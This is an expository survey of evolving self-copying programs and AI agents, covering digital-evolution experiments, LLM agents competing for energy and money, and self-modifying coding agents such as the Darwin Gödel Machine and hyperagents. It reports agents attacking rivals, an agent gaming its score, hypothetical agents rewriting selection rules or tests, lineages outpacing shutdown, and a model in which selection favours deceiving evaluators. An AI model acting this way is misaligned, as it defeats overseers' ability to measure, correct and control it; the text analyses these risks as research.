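In some systems, the evolving population also determines how hard the criterion is to meet. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolved mazes together with the agents that navigate them. As *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) explains, a navigator may reproduce if it solves at least one of the current mazes, and a maze may reproduce if at least one navigator solves it. A single run produced a wide range of increasingly complex mazes and agents that could solve them. The experimenters wrote the rule but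 didn't choose the mazes, and a navigator met the criterion whether it solved the easiest maze or the hardest.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) applies the idea to language models that evolve alongside the tasks they attempt. One filter removes models that produce gibberish, and another removes tasks that no model in the population can solve. The paper includes the gibberish filter because broken models could otherwise spread whenever their random output happened to match the right answer. Filters of this kind exclude the worst candidates without choosing among the rest.

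### Ranking populations whose members copy themselves

The experimenter may be unable to rank individual agents, for instance because there are too many or they copy themselves too quickly, but she might still be able to rank whole groups. Biologists who breed microbes are in this position, and *Artificial selection methods from evolutionary computing show promise for directed evolution* (Lalejini, Dolson and colleagues, 2022) simulates their work.

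The simulation has 96 separate populations, each with room for 1,000 small programs that copy themselves much as the organisms in Avida do. A new copy goes to a random place in its population and replaces whatever program was there. Removal within a population therefore does not depend on what the programs do, and the programs that copy themselves fastest spread.

The programs can perform 22 logical and arithmetical functions. Four of these each double the speed at which a program runs and therefore copies itself. The experimenters want the other 18, which don't benefit the program and use up time it could have spent copying itself. After 25 to 35 generations, they count how many programs in each population performed each of the 18 functions. They choose populations on that basis and start each new population with a random sample of ten programs from a chosen one. Each run repeats this cycle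 2,000 times.

Lalejini and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing, with 50 runs of each:

- *Elite* selection takes only the best population.
- *Top 10 per cent* takes the best ten.
- *Tournament* selection takes the best of four drawn at random, and repeats this 96 times.
- *Lexicase* selection puts the 18 functions in random order and goes through them one at a time, keeping only the populations that do best on each, until one is left. It uses a new order for every choice.
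- *Non-dominated elite* selection keeps every population unless another is at least as good on all 18 functions and better on one.
- Two controls ignore performance, either by choosing populations at random or by letting each population found one successor.

With each of the five methods that used performance, the best population did better than the best one under either control, so choosing among groups did influence what evolved inside them. But the differences were not always large, and no population in any run performed all 18 functions. Lexicase did best overall and was already ahead of every other method after ten cycles.

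For comparison, Lalejini and colleagues also evolved programs that couldn't copy themselves and selected them individually. With lexicase selection, 47 of 50 runs produced a single program that could perform all 22 functions. Only one run with elite selection did, and none with the other methods. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to self-copying. But the self-copying programs' fewer rounds of selection can't explain it, because selecting individuals still produced better programs when the experimenters cut those runs to 2,000 generations.

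Gardner explains that the selection term in Price's equation splits into a part between groups and a part within them. A function the experimenters want can covary positively with fitness between groups, because they favour populations that perform it, but negatively within each group, because it slows copying. If a function reduces a program's copying rate by 5 per cent and half of a population performs it at first, only about 18 per cent will after 30 generations. The experimenters then have one round of selection to make up the loss before another 30 generations begin.

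In preliminary tests, smaller founding samples worked better than larger ones, possibly because small samples differ more from one another and so give the experimenters more to choose between. Smaller founding samples would presumably also work better for a laboratory that ranked whole servers of self-copying agents. The laboratory would also do better to rank the servers often, before the fastest copiers took over each one.

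In a second experiment, Lalejini and colleagues removed the conflict by making all 18 functions also speed up copying. The best population under selection still outperformed the best in the controls. With lexicase selection, 30 of the 50 runs ended with all 18 functions present somewhere among the 96 populations. But elite, top 10 per cent and tournament selection covered fewer functions across the 96 populations than no selection did. Lalejini and colleagues suspect that these methods made the populations too similar, while populations left alone could diverge. They cite an experiment with real bacteria in which researchers repeatedly kept the top quarter of their communities. After six generations, every community descended from the one that had ranked first at the start, which left no other lineages to select among.

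## Competition for finite resources

Every population in a computer eventually runs short of something, usually memory, processor time or money. Agents gain control over their reproduction when they can increase their share of a scarce resource by their own actions. A shortage alone doesn't give them that control. The breeding laboratory, for example, has only 100 places, but the scheduler fills all of them.

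### Growth under a fixed total

Suppose the experimenter lets two variants copy themselves. The slower one grows at a rate of 1.0 a day and the faster one at 1.1, so without limits they multiply by about 2.7 and 3.0 each day. The faster variant starts as 1 per cent of the population. After t days, the ratio of faster to slower agents is

(1/99) × e^(1.1t) / e^(1.0t) = (1/99) × e^(0.1t).

The two are equally common when e^(0.1t) = 99, which happens at t = ln 99 / 0.1, or about 46 days. By then, each of the original slower agents would have about 10²⁰ descendants, so no real computer could hold them.

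Now put the same agents on a server with 1,000 places, all of them full, where each new copy replaces an agent chosen at random. If p is the faster variant's share, the population copies itself at an average rate of 1.0 + 0.1p, and the server must delete agents at the same rate to keep the total constant. Subtracting deletions from births gives

dp/dt = p × [1.1 − (1.0 + 0.1p)] = 0.1p(1 − p).

Random deletions don't change the ratio, so the faster variant still needs about 46 days to reach half. But the slower variant now shrinks from 990 agents to 500 by day 46 and to about 10 by day 92, even though it copies itself as fast as before. Without a limit, its share of the growing population would still have fallen, but no agents would have been deleted.

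A full server also makes luck more important. If births and deletions happen at random times, a faster variant that starts with ten members dies out in almost 40% of runs.

The faster variant takes over in this model because growth is exponential, meaning that twice as many agents make twice as many copies. Szathmáry and Gladkikh (1989), in *Sub-exponential growth and coexistence of non-enzymatically replicating templates*, showed what happens when growth is slower than that. They modelled molecules whose copies tend to stick to the originals and block further copying, so that the number of new copies rises only with the square root of the number of molecules. With a constant total, the population of each variant then follows

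dn/dt = k√n − φn,

where k is its copying rate and φ is the removal rate that all variants share. A variant's numbers settle when √n = k/φ, so they are proportional to k². With copying rates of 1.0 and 1.1, the 1,000 places would end up divided roughly 452 to 548, and neither variant would disappear. A variant that becomes rare makes more copies per member, which brings it back.

AI agents could coexist for a similar reason if members of a lineage mainly hindered each other, for example by selling the same service to the same few customers. An experimenter shouldn't count on this, because copying a file doesn't stop the original from being copied again.

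### When taking from rivals pays

Deleting a rival doesn't give an agent more descendants when space is unlimited, but on a full server it opens a place for another copy. If the next copy made by any agent fills that place, a lineage with 1 per cent of the population gets it only about 1 per cent of the time, so destroying rivals does little for a rare lineage. An agent that fills the place with its own copy gets the whole benefit. If each member of a lineage did this once every ten days, the lineage's growth rate would rise by 0.1 a day, which equals the faster variant's entire advantage, without its members copying faster or solving any programming tasks.

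An experimenter can prevent this competition by giving each agent a fixed quota. But once agents copy themselves, the laboratory's present quota for each agent is not enough to prevent it. Each copy gets its own quota, so a lineage can increase its share by making more copies.

The experimenter would have to give the quota to the lineage. If each of 100 founding agents gets ten of the 1,000 places for itself and its descendants, a lineage that copies itself 10 per cent faster stays at 1 per cent of the population. A faster-copying mutant can still displace its relatives within the lineage, but this selection is much weaker. A single mutant with a 10 per cent advantage has about a 15 per cent chance of taking over its lineage's ten places, compared with 10 per cent for a mutant with no advantage. In an undivided population of 1,000, those chances would be about 9 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

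These quotas work only if agents can't get around them. The scheduler must track which lineage each copy belongs to, and agents must not be able to run code on another lineage's allotment. One of Tierra's programs, for example, doubled its share of processor time.

### Avida pays for useful work

Avida lets programs copy themselves but rewards them with processor time for tasks that the experimenter has chosen. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* (Fortuna, 2022) describes each program as a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. The program copies itself one instruction at a time on its own virtual processor, much as Tierra's programs do.

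The programs live on a grid whose edges wrap around, with one program in each cell. Usually, a new copy goes into a cell near its parent and destroys any program already there. The parent can't choose which program its copy destroys. The experimenter can instead have copies placed anywhere on the grid, which lets a successful lineage spread faster.

Each program has a "merit", a number that sets how much processor time it gets relative to the others. A program with twice the merit of another executes twice as many instructions in the same time. Programs can raise their merit by performing logic operations. Avida gives a program binary numbers, and when the program outputs a number, Avida checks whether it is the result of one of nine operations on those inputs. If it is, Avida multiplies the program's merit by a bonus the experimenter set for that operation.

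A program's copying rate is roughly its merit divided by the number of instructions it executes per copy. Suppose a task adds 10 per cent to the number of instructions. If the bonus for the task doubles merit, doing the task raises the copying rate by 82 per cent. If the bonus raises merit by only 5 per cent, doing the task lowers the rate by about 5 per cent, and selection will tend to remove the task. The experimenter can therefore use bonuses to favour a task, but the bonus must raise merit by a larger percentage than the task raises the number of instructions.

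Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used these bonuses in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study EQU, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and reports where they match. They started 50 populations, each with room for 3,600 programs, from an ancestor that could copy itself but perform none of the nine operations. The simplest operations doubled a program's merit, harder ones earned larger bonuses, and EQU multiplied merit by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a bonus, and it evolved in none of them.

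Rewarding the simpler operations mattered because EQU could then evolve from parts that had already earned bonuses. The experimenters used the bonuses to strongly influence what evolved, but they didn't choose the parents. A program could also gain an advantage by copying itself in fewer steps.

These bonuses stay the same however many programs perform a task. The experimenter can instead tie a task to a resource that flows in at a limited rate and that programs use up by performing the task. The bonus then shrinks as more programs take up the task, which gives an advantage to programs that do something else. Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004) found in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* that this can split a population into several coexisting types, and that the number of types was highest when resources were neither very scarce nor very plentiful.

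In the coding laboratory, the way the experimenter shares out computing time could give agents a reason to sabotage each other. Suppose she divides 1,000 hours a day in proportion to the number of tasks each agent solves. An agent that accounts for 1 per cent of the solved tasks would get ten hours. If it made the other agents fail half the tasks they would otherwise have solved, it would get almost 20 hours for the same work. Giving agents a fixed number of minutes for each solved task would remove this reason for sabotage, but she wouldn't know in advance how much computing time she would need.

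### Language models that can take each other's energy

In the laboratory, sabotage would bypass the experimenter's payment rule. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, instead let agents take from others. Their simulation is based on Sugarscape, a well-known 1990s model in which simple agents gather sugar on a grid. In their version, a language model controls each agent.

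An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays put. It gains 50 units when it finds an energy source, and producing an offspring takes 150. An agent that runs out of energy dies. It can also give energy to a nearby agent, or kill one and take its energy, so killing an agent with 300 units yields enough energy to produce two offspring.

In the first reproduction experiment, energy was plentiful and agents couldn't attack or share. The population grew exponentially for 200 steps, although the agents' prompt included no goal. Most agents reproduced soon after they had enough energy, while some saved much more first. Masumori and Ikegami ran this experiment only with GPT-4o-mini because running a growing population of language models was too expensive.

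They then allowed attacks and sharing, and blocked reproduction whenever there were 60 agents or more. Over 1,000 steps, only agents running on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked others. GPT-4o agents also shared a lot, while GPT-4.1-mini agents shared little and kept trying to reproduce.

A harsher test gave two agents 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials. When the prompt included the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", the attack rate fell to 17 per cent for GPT-4o and to zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed at 50 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

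Masumori and Ikegami's results are too weak to support their claims that the agents show evidence of "genuine survival instincts" and that larger models are more aggressive. All the attack rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per model, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. The prompt also told the agents that they could kill others to get their energy. A model that attacks after being told this may be following a familiar kind of story, which would help explain why one sentence about a game had such a large effect.

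The experiments also don't show aggression evolving. Masumori and Ikegami report no inherited differences among the agents in a run, so selection had nothing to act on.

Agents may also take from a shared supply without attacking anyone. In *The agents, they just want to talk*, the blogger snats gave GPT-5.6 agents a limited budget of tokens, the units of text a language model produces, and a common pool they could draw more from. The agents could also take tokens from each other, although their instructions didn't mention this. The blogger reports a "tragedy of the commons", in which individuals use up a resource that all of them need. However, these agents had explicit instructions to live as long as possible, and they couldn't reproduce.

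### Spore.fun and the market for tokens

Spore.fun moved the competition out of the simulator and into cryptocurrency markets. Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched it in December 2024. Hu and Rong (2025) studied it in *Spore in the Wild*, using public transactions, the original agent's posts on X and interviews with two developers. Each agent is a language model with its own wallet and social media account, and it runs inside protected hardware that keeps outsiders from reading or changing its code.

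A new agent issues a cryptocurrency token and promotes it online, and the proceeds are meant to pay for its computing. If the token's total valuation reaches $500,000, the agent may reproduce by copying a file of settings, such as how often it posts, with some random changes. If the token doesn't reach that valuation within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent is supposed to destroy itself.

This is a threshold, but traders rather than the experimenters determine whether an agent meets it, because they decide what its token is worth. They may buy the token because the agent is useful, because it is funny or because they expect someone else to pay more. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), holders of the parent's token also influence inheritance by voting on proposals that determine the characteristics of its offspring.

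Hu and Rong count 13 offspring: two in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still alive. Its token had a market value of $1.1 million, but its wallet held about $114,000.

Hu and Rong report that self-funding and reproduction worked as designed, but the record doesn't show that better agents left more offspring. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that the first two offspring, Adam and Eve, attracted large sums almost as soon as their tokens went on sale. Hu and Rong say Adam and Eve had identical genetic code, so inherited settings can't explain any difference between those two. With only 13 births, luck and the state of the market could easily outweigh any effect of the settings.

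The agents also relied on human help. Automated traders watched the wallets that paid for new tokens and bought up the first supply before ordinary buyers could. The developers wrote the defences against this, although Hu and Rong describe the response as an evolutionary arms race. The developers first spread the money over seven candidate launches, and later had agents abandon any launch that looked suspicious. They could also terminate any agent with a kill switch, and X could suspend its account.

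### Agents that pay for their own hosting

Several projects in 2026 have tried to make agents cover their own costs while relying less heavily on speculation. The idea is older than these projects. Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami (2024) report in *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* that they ran a self-copying program on an Ethereum test network in 2022, as a first step towards artificial agents that live for themselves rather than as tools for people.

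Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that such an agent's expected revenue must at least cover the cost of running the model, renting computers, using outside services, making payments and retrying failed work. For its lineage to survive attempts to shut it down, new copies must also appear faster than people remove old ones.

An agent that only breaks even can keep running but cannot pay for offspring. Suppose an agent costs $3 a day to run and a copy costs $90 to set up. An agent that earns $3.30 a day saves 30 cents and can afford a copy every 300 days. One that earns 10 per cent more saves 63 cents a day and can afford a copy every 143 days, so a small advantage in earnings more than doubles its rate of reproduction. If customers spend a fixed amount in total, each new agent reduces what the others can earn, until the average agent barely covers its costs. Small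 advantages would then matter more, and selection would favour any way of earning slightly more or spending slightly less, including fraud if it were profitable.

Qu and colleagues consider self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility, but say there is limited evidence of agents supporting themselves for long periods. They cite a 2025 result in which a leading agent succeeded on only 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects in a benchmark. That figure probably understates what current agents can do, but the benchmark didn't measure profit.

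The engineer Sigil Wen made the boldest claim when he announced his Automaton in February 2026. He said he had built the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", Bankless reported. His software gives existing language models a wallet and lets them rent servers and register web domains. But the project's website, quoted in Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, described reproduction as a future event: "And when it succeeds, it will reproduce." Wen is also the source of the statement that the first Automaton was already earning money, and he didn't say there whether the earnings covered the costs.

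More is known about iLands, a platform that appeared in July 2026, because its agents began asking strangers for work. Users create the agents, which have a limited token budget and stop running when it runs out unless someone adds money. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a stream of emails from these agents to the news site Futurism. One agent, Yun, had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform. Its listing had received "zero orders in 26 days" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026).

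Another agent, Pip, did better after a Cambridge philosopher posted its email online. Newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία* reports the company's account that one user gave Pip a job worth $20 and another paid it $50 to describe what it is like to be an AI agent. The second payment suggests that an agent might earn more as a curiosity than by doing useful work.

By September, 173 agents had run out of money and stopped, according to Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”*, while the company counted more than 89,000 agents in early October. Many of the others may still have been spending their initial budgets, so the small number of stopped agents isn't evidence that the rest were supporting themselves. Users, not agents, start the copying on iLands, so an agent that earns money stays active longer but doesn't necessarily leave descendants.

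*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) went further with reproduction, although only in simulation. Its EternalSeedBox is a fleet of servers that share freely licensed videos. Every 12 hours, each server follows fixed rules to decide whether to pay its rent, set up a copy or do nothing. A server about to run out of money sends what remains to the richest server it can find. Each copy inherits its parent's "caution" value with a slight change. This value determines how much money a server must have left after reproducing.

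In one run, the first server received €10,000 and no further income. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 days, and the last one expired on day 153. At €3.27 per server per day, the money could pay for only about 3,060 days of server time in total. Copying sooner gave a lineage more members but could not increase that total.

In the other run, servers received an artificial income, and the fleet lasted 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. The simulator paid out more as the fleet grew, so a new server didn't reduce the others' average income. Random draws decided which servers got more. Income stopped when the fleet reached 60 servers and resumed when it fell to 40. Servers could differ in how they spent their money, but they couldn't earn more by providing a better service.

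After day 200, the less cautious half of the servers reproduced about 50 per cent faster than the more cautious half while income was flowing, and died slightly less often during the pauses. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured low caution, but the make-up of the fleet doesn't clearly support this. On day 450, the most cautious of three groups made up 43 per cent of the fleet and the least cautious 40 per cent. It is hard to tell how much selection contributed, because there was only one run and the mutation rule pulls every copy's caution back towards the middle.

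Dogariu and Pouwelse say that the fleet, once started, can obtain and pay for its own hardware without a human operator. They tested nearly unchanged server code, but with a private copy of the Bitcoin network, an imitation of the hosting market and containers on a single workstation. In the prototype, every server checks the project's code repository once a minute and installs any changes, so anyone who can edit the repository can still change the rules of reproduction for the whole fleet.

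## Whether agents can rewrite what they pass on

In the breeding laboratory, the scheduler copies each parent from a clean file and a separate language model alters the copies. If the experimenter instead lets each parent alter its own copies, she may lose control of reproduction, depending on what the parent can edit.

### Four things an agent might edit

An agent might have permission to change:

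- its task skills, such as the prompt and tools it uses to solve programming tasks
- the procedure that produces variants, meaning the instructions and code it follows when it alters a copy
- its copying code, which makes the copies and decides which agents to copy (at present the scheduler does both)
- the test that scores it

An agent with better task skills leaves more copies only if it scores higher on the experimenter's test. Editing the copying code or the test changes the link between performance and reproduction. Suppose the agent ranked 63rd adds a line to the selection rule that always puts it and its descendants among the 20 parents. It leaves five copies in the first round, and those leave 25 in the second. By the third round its descendants fill all 20 parent places, so the next 100 agents all descend from it, and none of them had to solve a task. An agent that edits the test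 to give its own lineage full marks gets the same result, even though the scheduler still copies the top 20 as instructed.

An edit to a shared test matters only if it changes the ranking, so adding ten points to every score would make no difference. Deleting the hardest tasks would help agents that are good at easy ones, even if the agent that made the edit isn't one of them.

If the agents can edit the test, a better test won't stop them from cheating, because they can edit that one too.

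The procedure that produces variants affects reproduction less directly, by changing how many of an agent's copies work rather than how many it gets. Suppose two agents have the same score and get five copies each. One edits carefully and four of its copies work, while only two of the other's do. Broken copies score zero and leave no descendants, so the careful agent has twice as many copies that could become parents. Selection can therefore favour careful editing even though the test never measured it. Because an unchanged copy is the least likely to break, the laboratory could end up with agents that hardly change their copies, and scores would stop rising.

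An agent could also gain access to the other parts through its procedure. If the procedure can write to the folder that holds the scheduler, an agent officially allowed to edit only its procedure can use it to change the copying code. The four parts are separate only if file permissions prevent such changes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier *Goedel Machines* describes a problem solver that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements, once it has proved that the rewrite will help. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes to an AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which takes its name from Schmidhuber's idea, replaces the proof with a test. Boudry counts the system as breeding, while Müller and colleagues place it nearer the ecosystem setting. It starts with a single coding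 agent, which is a fixed language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files.

The system then produces 80 new agents, one at a time or a few in parallel. In the experiments on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, it makes each one as follows:

1. The program chooses a parent from the archive, which starts with only the first agent.
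2. A second language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed, together with the task's hidden tests, and proposes one general improvement to the parent's code.
3. The parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code, and the result is the child.
4. The program tests the child on ten coding tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. It tests the strongest agents on 200.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, the program stores it in the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the program discards it.

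In step 1, the program gives each agent a weight,

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of being chosen is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to be chosen. The rule therefore favours high scores but keeps returning to agents that the program has rarely used.

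The agents can edit their task skills. They can also edit part of the procedure that produces variants, because the same code that solves programming tasks carries out step 3. They can't edit the second model's instructions, the selection rule or the archive. Zhang and colleagues leave changes to the selection rule and the archive for future work.

Even so, the scores don't fully determine how many descendants an agent leaves. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3 per cent of the children could still edit code, so the number of children an agent added to the archive also depended on how well it edited. The selection rule limits this effect, because an agent becomes less likely to be chosen as it accumulates working children. If two agents have the same score but one is twice as likely to produce a working child, that agent will leave roughly 1.4 to 2 times as many, with the ratio falling towards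 1.4 as the run gets longer.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, and repeated both experiments with parts of the system removed or changed. The table gives the best scores.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
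| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the first agent made every edit, later agents could improve at solving tasks but never used those improvements to edit code. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Without the archive, the system gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. So the archive, which the agents couldn't change, contributed more than letting improved agents do the editing.

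The archive probably helped because a bad edit didn't end the search. Two agents in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents. Always choosing the highest scorer would have made such a lineage less likely to continue. The best agents had gained more precise editing tools, and they made several attempts at a task and picked the best result.

The Polyglot comparison is less certain than the SWE-bench one, because a gap of 10 points on 50 tasks is only five tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But on the whole benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7 per cent, up from 14.2 per cent for the first agent, so the 50-task score overstated the gain.

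The improvements also carried over to other language models, though unevenly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent 59.5 per cent. On Polyglot, with the same model, the score rose only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot gain of about one point is weak support.

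The hidden tests in step 2 gave the agents a chance to cheat, because the second model could have passed on the answers and the parent could have written them into the child's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and saw no sign of this. But when they made a preliminary attempt to use the system to reduce hallucination, in which a language model makes things up, an agent reportedly gamed its score, raising it without fixing the problem.

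An agent may be able to defeat a test it isn't allowed to edit by controlling something the test reads, such as a log the agent writes. The false improvement would count towards reproduction just as a real one would, until somebody noticed and repaired the test.

### Can agents in later systems choose the parents?

Several related systems let agents edit more of their own code, but most don't let them choose which agents become parents. SICA, a self-improving coding agent, edits its entire codebase. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system tests the agents on benchmarks, and the best one becomes the editor for the next round. The last row of the table above imitates this rule.

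The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes what selection is based on. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides evolution by "clade-level metaproductivity", which combines the performance of an agent's descendants (a clade is a lineage). Cattle breeders similarly judge a bull by how much milk his daughters give. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore be a good parent if its descendants do well. Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure for every agent could imitate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

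The Huxley-Gödel Machine's designers chose this measure, so selecting agents by their descendants does not by itself give the agents control over reproduction. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list the Huxley-Gödel Machine among the successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine and say that the Darwin Gödel Machine and its derivatives rely on fixed, handcrafted mechanisms for self-improvement.

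Their own system goes further by letting agents edit the whole procedure that produces variants, including the part that decides what to improve. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which solves the tasks, with a meta agent, which edits the code of both. The first meta agent starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the codebase.

Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents on predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They report the median of five runs for each method. Accuracy on the papers rose from zero to 0.710, and the robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the first meta agent made every edit, the results were zero and 0.213. The first agent scored zero on the papers because its answers were badly formatted, so part of the gain came from learning the required format. The original Darwin Gödel Machine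 scored zero on both tasks, but a version that people had adapted to each task scored 0.590 and 0.348. The hyperagents' lead over that version was not statistically significant.

A further experiment separated skill at editing agents from skill at the task. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and used them to produce agents that grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. These graders were much better than those the initial meta agent produced, and nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred meta agent rather than the transferred task agent. Agents can therefore inherit improvements in the procedure that produces variants and use them on a new task.

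In the main experiments, agents couldn't edit the selection rule or the tests. The rule resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but it compares each agent with the average of the current top three, so an agent becomes less likely to be a parent as others overtake it. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) describes edits that may change the agent and permitted parts of the search procedure, but not the evaluator. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), which builds on hyperagents, also keeps the selection rule fixed.

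The exception is a set of preliminary tests in which Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents modify the selection rule. They report early signs that the agents can rediscover and adapt known search strategies, but leave open whether agents can reliably find better rules than people can. A better rule might speed up progress, but an edited rule could also ignore the agents' test scores. Experimenters could then still measure performance with a fixed test, but the results would no longer influence which agents reproduced.

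### Agents that change while they work

The systems above edit an agent's code between tests, so each version gets its own score before it can become a parent. Rana and Singh describe how an agent in Continual Harness, which Karten and colleagues presented in 2026, can revise its prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during a run. It can also combine these revisions with updates to the underlying language model without restarting the environment. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-Agent, which similarly changes its tools while working on a software problem.

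An agent that rewrites its own files but is never copied resembles a person learning on the job, and a single agent like this does not evolve. But if the laboratory's scheduler copied an agent's working files instead of the clean file, the copies would inherit whatever code the agent had written during its test, including what it had learned. Such inheritance is rare in biology, and it could let a lineage change many times in a single round.

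The score would also become a less reliable measure of what the scheduler copies. Suppose an agent revises its memory after each of 50 tasks. Its score combines the results of many versions, but its copies inherit only the last one, which may never have attempted a task. If the last revision was a mistake, the scheduler would still make five copies of the agent because earlier versions scored well. The experimenter could prevent this by freezing the agent's files and testing it again before copying it.

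Memories can also carry traits unrelated to the tasks. If the scheduler grants requests for copies at random and copies inherit memories, an agent's note reminding itself to ask often would spread with the copies it produced. As long as the scheduler starts every copy from a clean file, the note disappears at the end of the round.

### What happens when programs design their successors

Harris models a population that can edit its task skills and the procedure that produces variants, but not its copying code or the test. A program m designs a successor n with probability Q(n, m). People set f, the computing resources that each program gets for its descendants, and f serves as realised fitness.

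Self-designing programs differ from randomly mutating ones because one redesign can change almost everything, and a lineage may never return to an earlier design. Harris therefore arranges the possible programs as a tree with endless branches, where each program appears at one point and its possible successors branch off from it.

A program's own fitness is a poor guide to how its lineage will do, since its successors may be much better or worse. Harris instead uses the lineage exponent, which measures a lineage's growth per generation in the long run. If F₀ is the program's fitness and F₁, F₂ and so on are the average fitnesses of its descendants in later generations, the lineage exponent is the value that

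(F₀ × F₁ × … × F_(s−1))^(1/s)

approaches as the number of generations s increases. This is a geometric mean, so one bad generation can cancel the benefit of several good ones.

For example, suppose that fitness in lineage A alternates between 6 and 1, while every program in lineage B has a fitness of 3. A has the higher average fitness, 3.5, and after one generation it is twice as large as B. But A's lineage exponent is √6, or about 2.45, and B's is 3. After 20 generations, B is about 58 times as large as A, even though A's first program was fitter than B's.

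A descendant can't have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant produces. Harris describes the result as winnowing. When all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent falls below that of the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, however well it does at first. (If growth keeps changing over longer and longer periods, the formula may never settle on a value, and Harris then works with upper and lower limits.)

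The procedure that produces variants can affect reproduction even when people control all the resources. If two programs receive the same amount of computing today, the one that designs better successors will have more descendants later. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's measure, which is based on how an agent's descendants perform, is meant to capture something similar.

### When fitness reaches its maximum

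Nothing so far guarantees that fitness will rise. Harris first considers a mild safeguard, in which every program has at least a fixed chance η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. Long-run growth then can't fall below η times the highest reachable fitness. If η is 0.2 and the highest reachable fitness is 5, the floor is 1, which is a weak guarantee. Average fitness can also rise and fall forever.

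Locked copies give a stronger guarantee. If fitness has an upper limit, they bring average fitness to its maximum. The proof compares how fast locked and unlocked programs can multiply. If every program has at least a chance η of leaving a locked copy, unlocked programs lose at least a fraction η of their offspring to the locked group in each generation. With a maximum fitness of 5 and η equal to 0.1, the unlocked group can multiply by at most 4.5 per generation. Locked copies of the best programs multiply by almost 5, so the locked group takes over.

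The drawback of this result is that a population made up almost entirely of locked copies has nearly stopped redesigning itself. Something outside the programs also has to enforce the lock. If a program could edit its copying code, it could make a "locked" copy that later unlocked itself, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Without an upper limit on fitness, locking guarantees much less. A new program may be so much fitter than its predecessors that its offspring outnumber the earlier locked copies, even if many of those offspring barely work. Harris shows that a large share of the population can then have a fitness of zero at any time, while average fitness keeps reaching new peaks.

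### Why selection can favour deception

High fitness benefits the experimenter only if f rewards what she wants. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one earned by being useful and the other by deceiving their evaluator. If fitness reaches its maximum and some programs can come close to the highest value of both parts at once, selection pushes both parts to those values.

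Suppose people give an agent up to 60 hours of computing time for useful work, and it can obtain up to 40 more by making its work look better than it is. Under Harris's conditions, the population approaches the full 100 hours, so the agents end up as useful and as deceptive as they can be.

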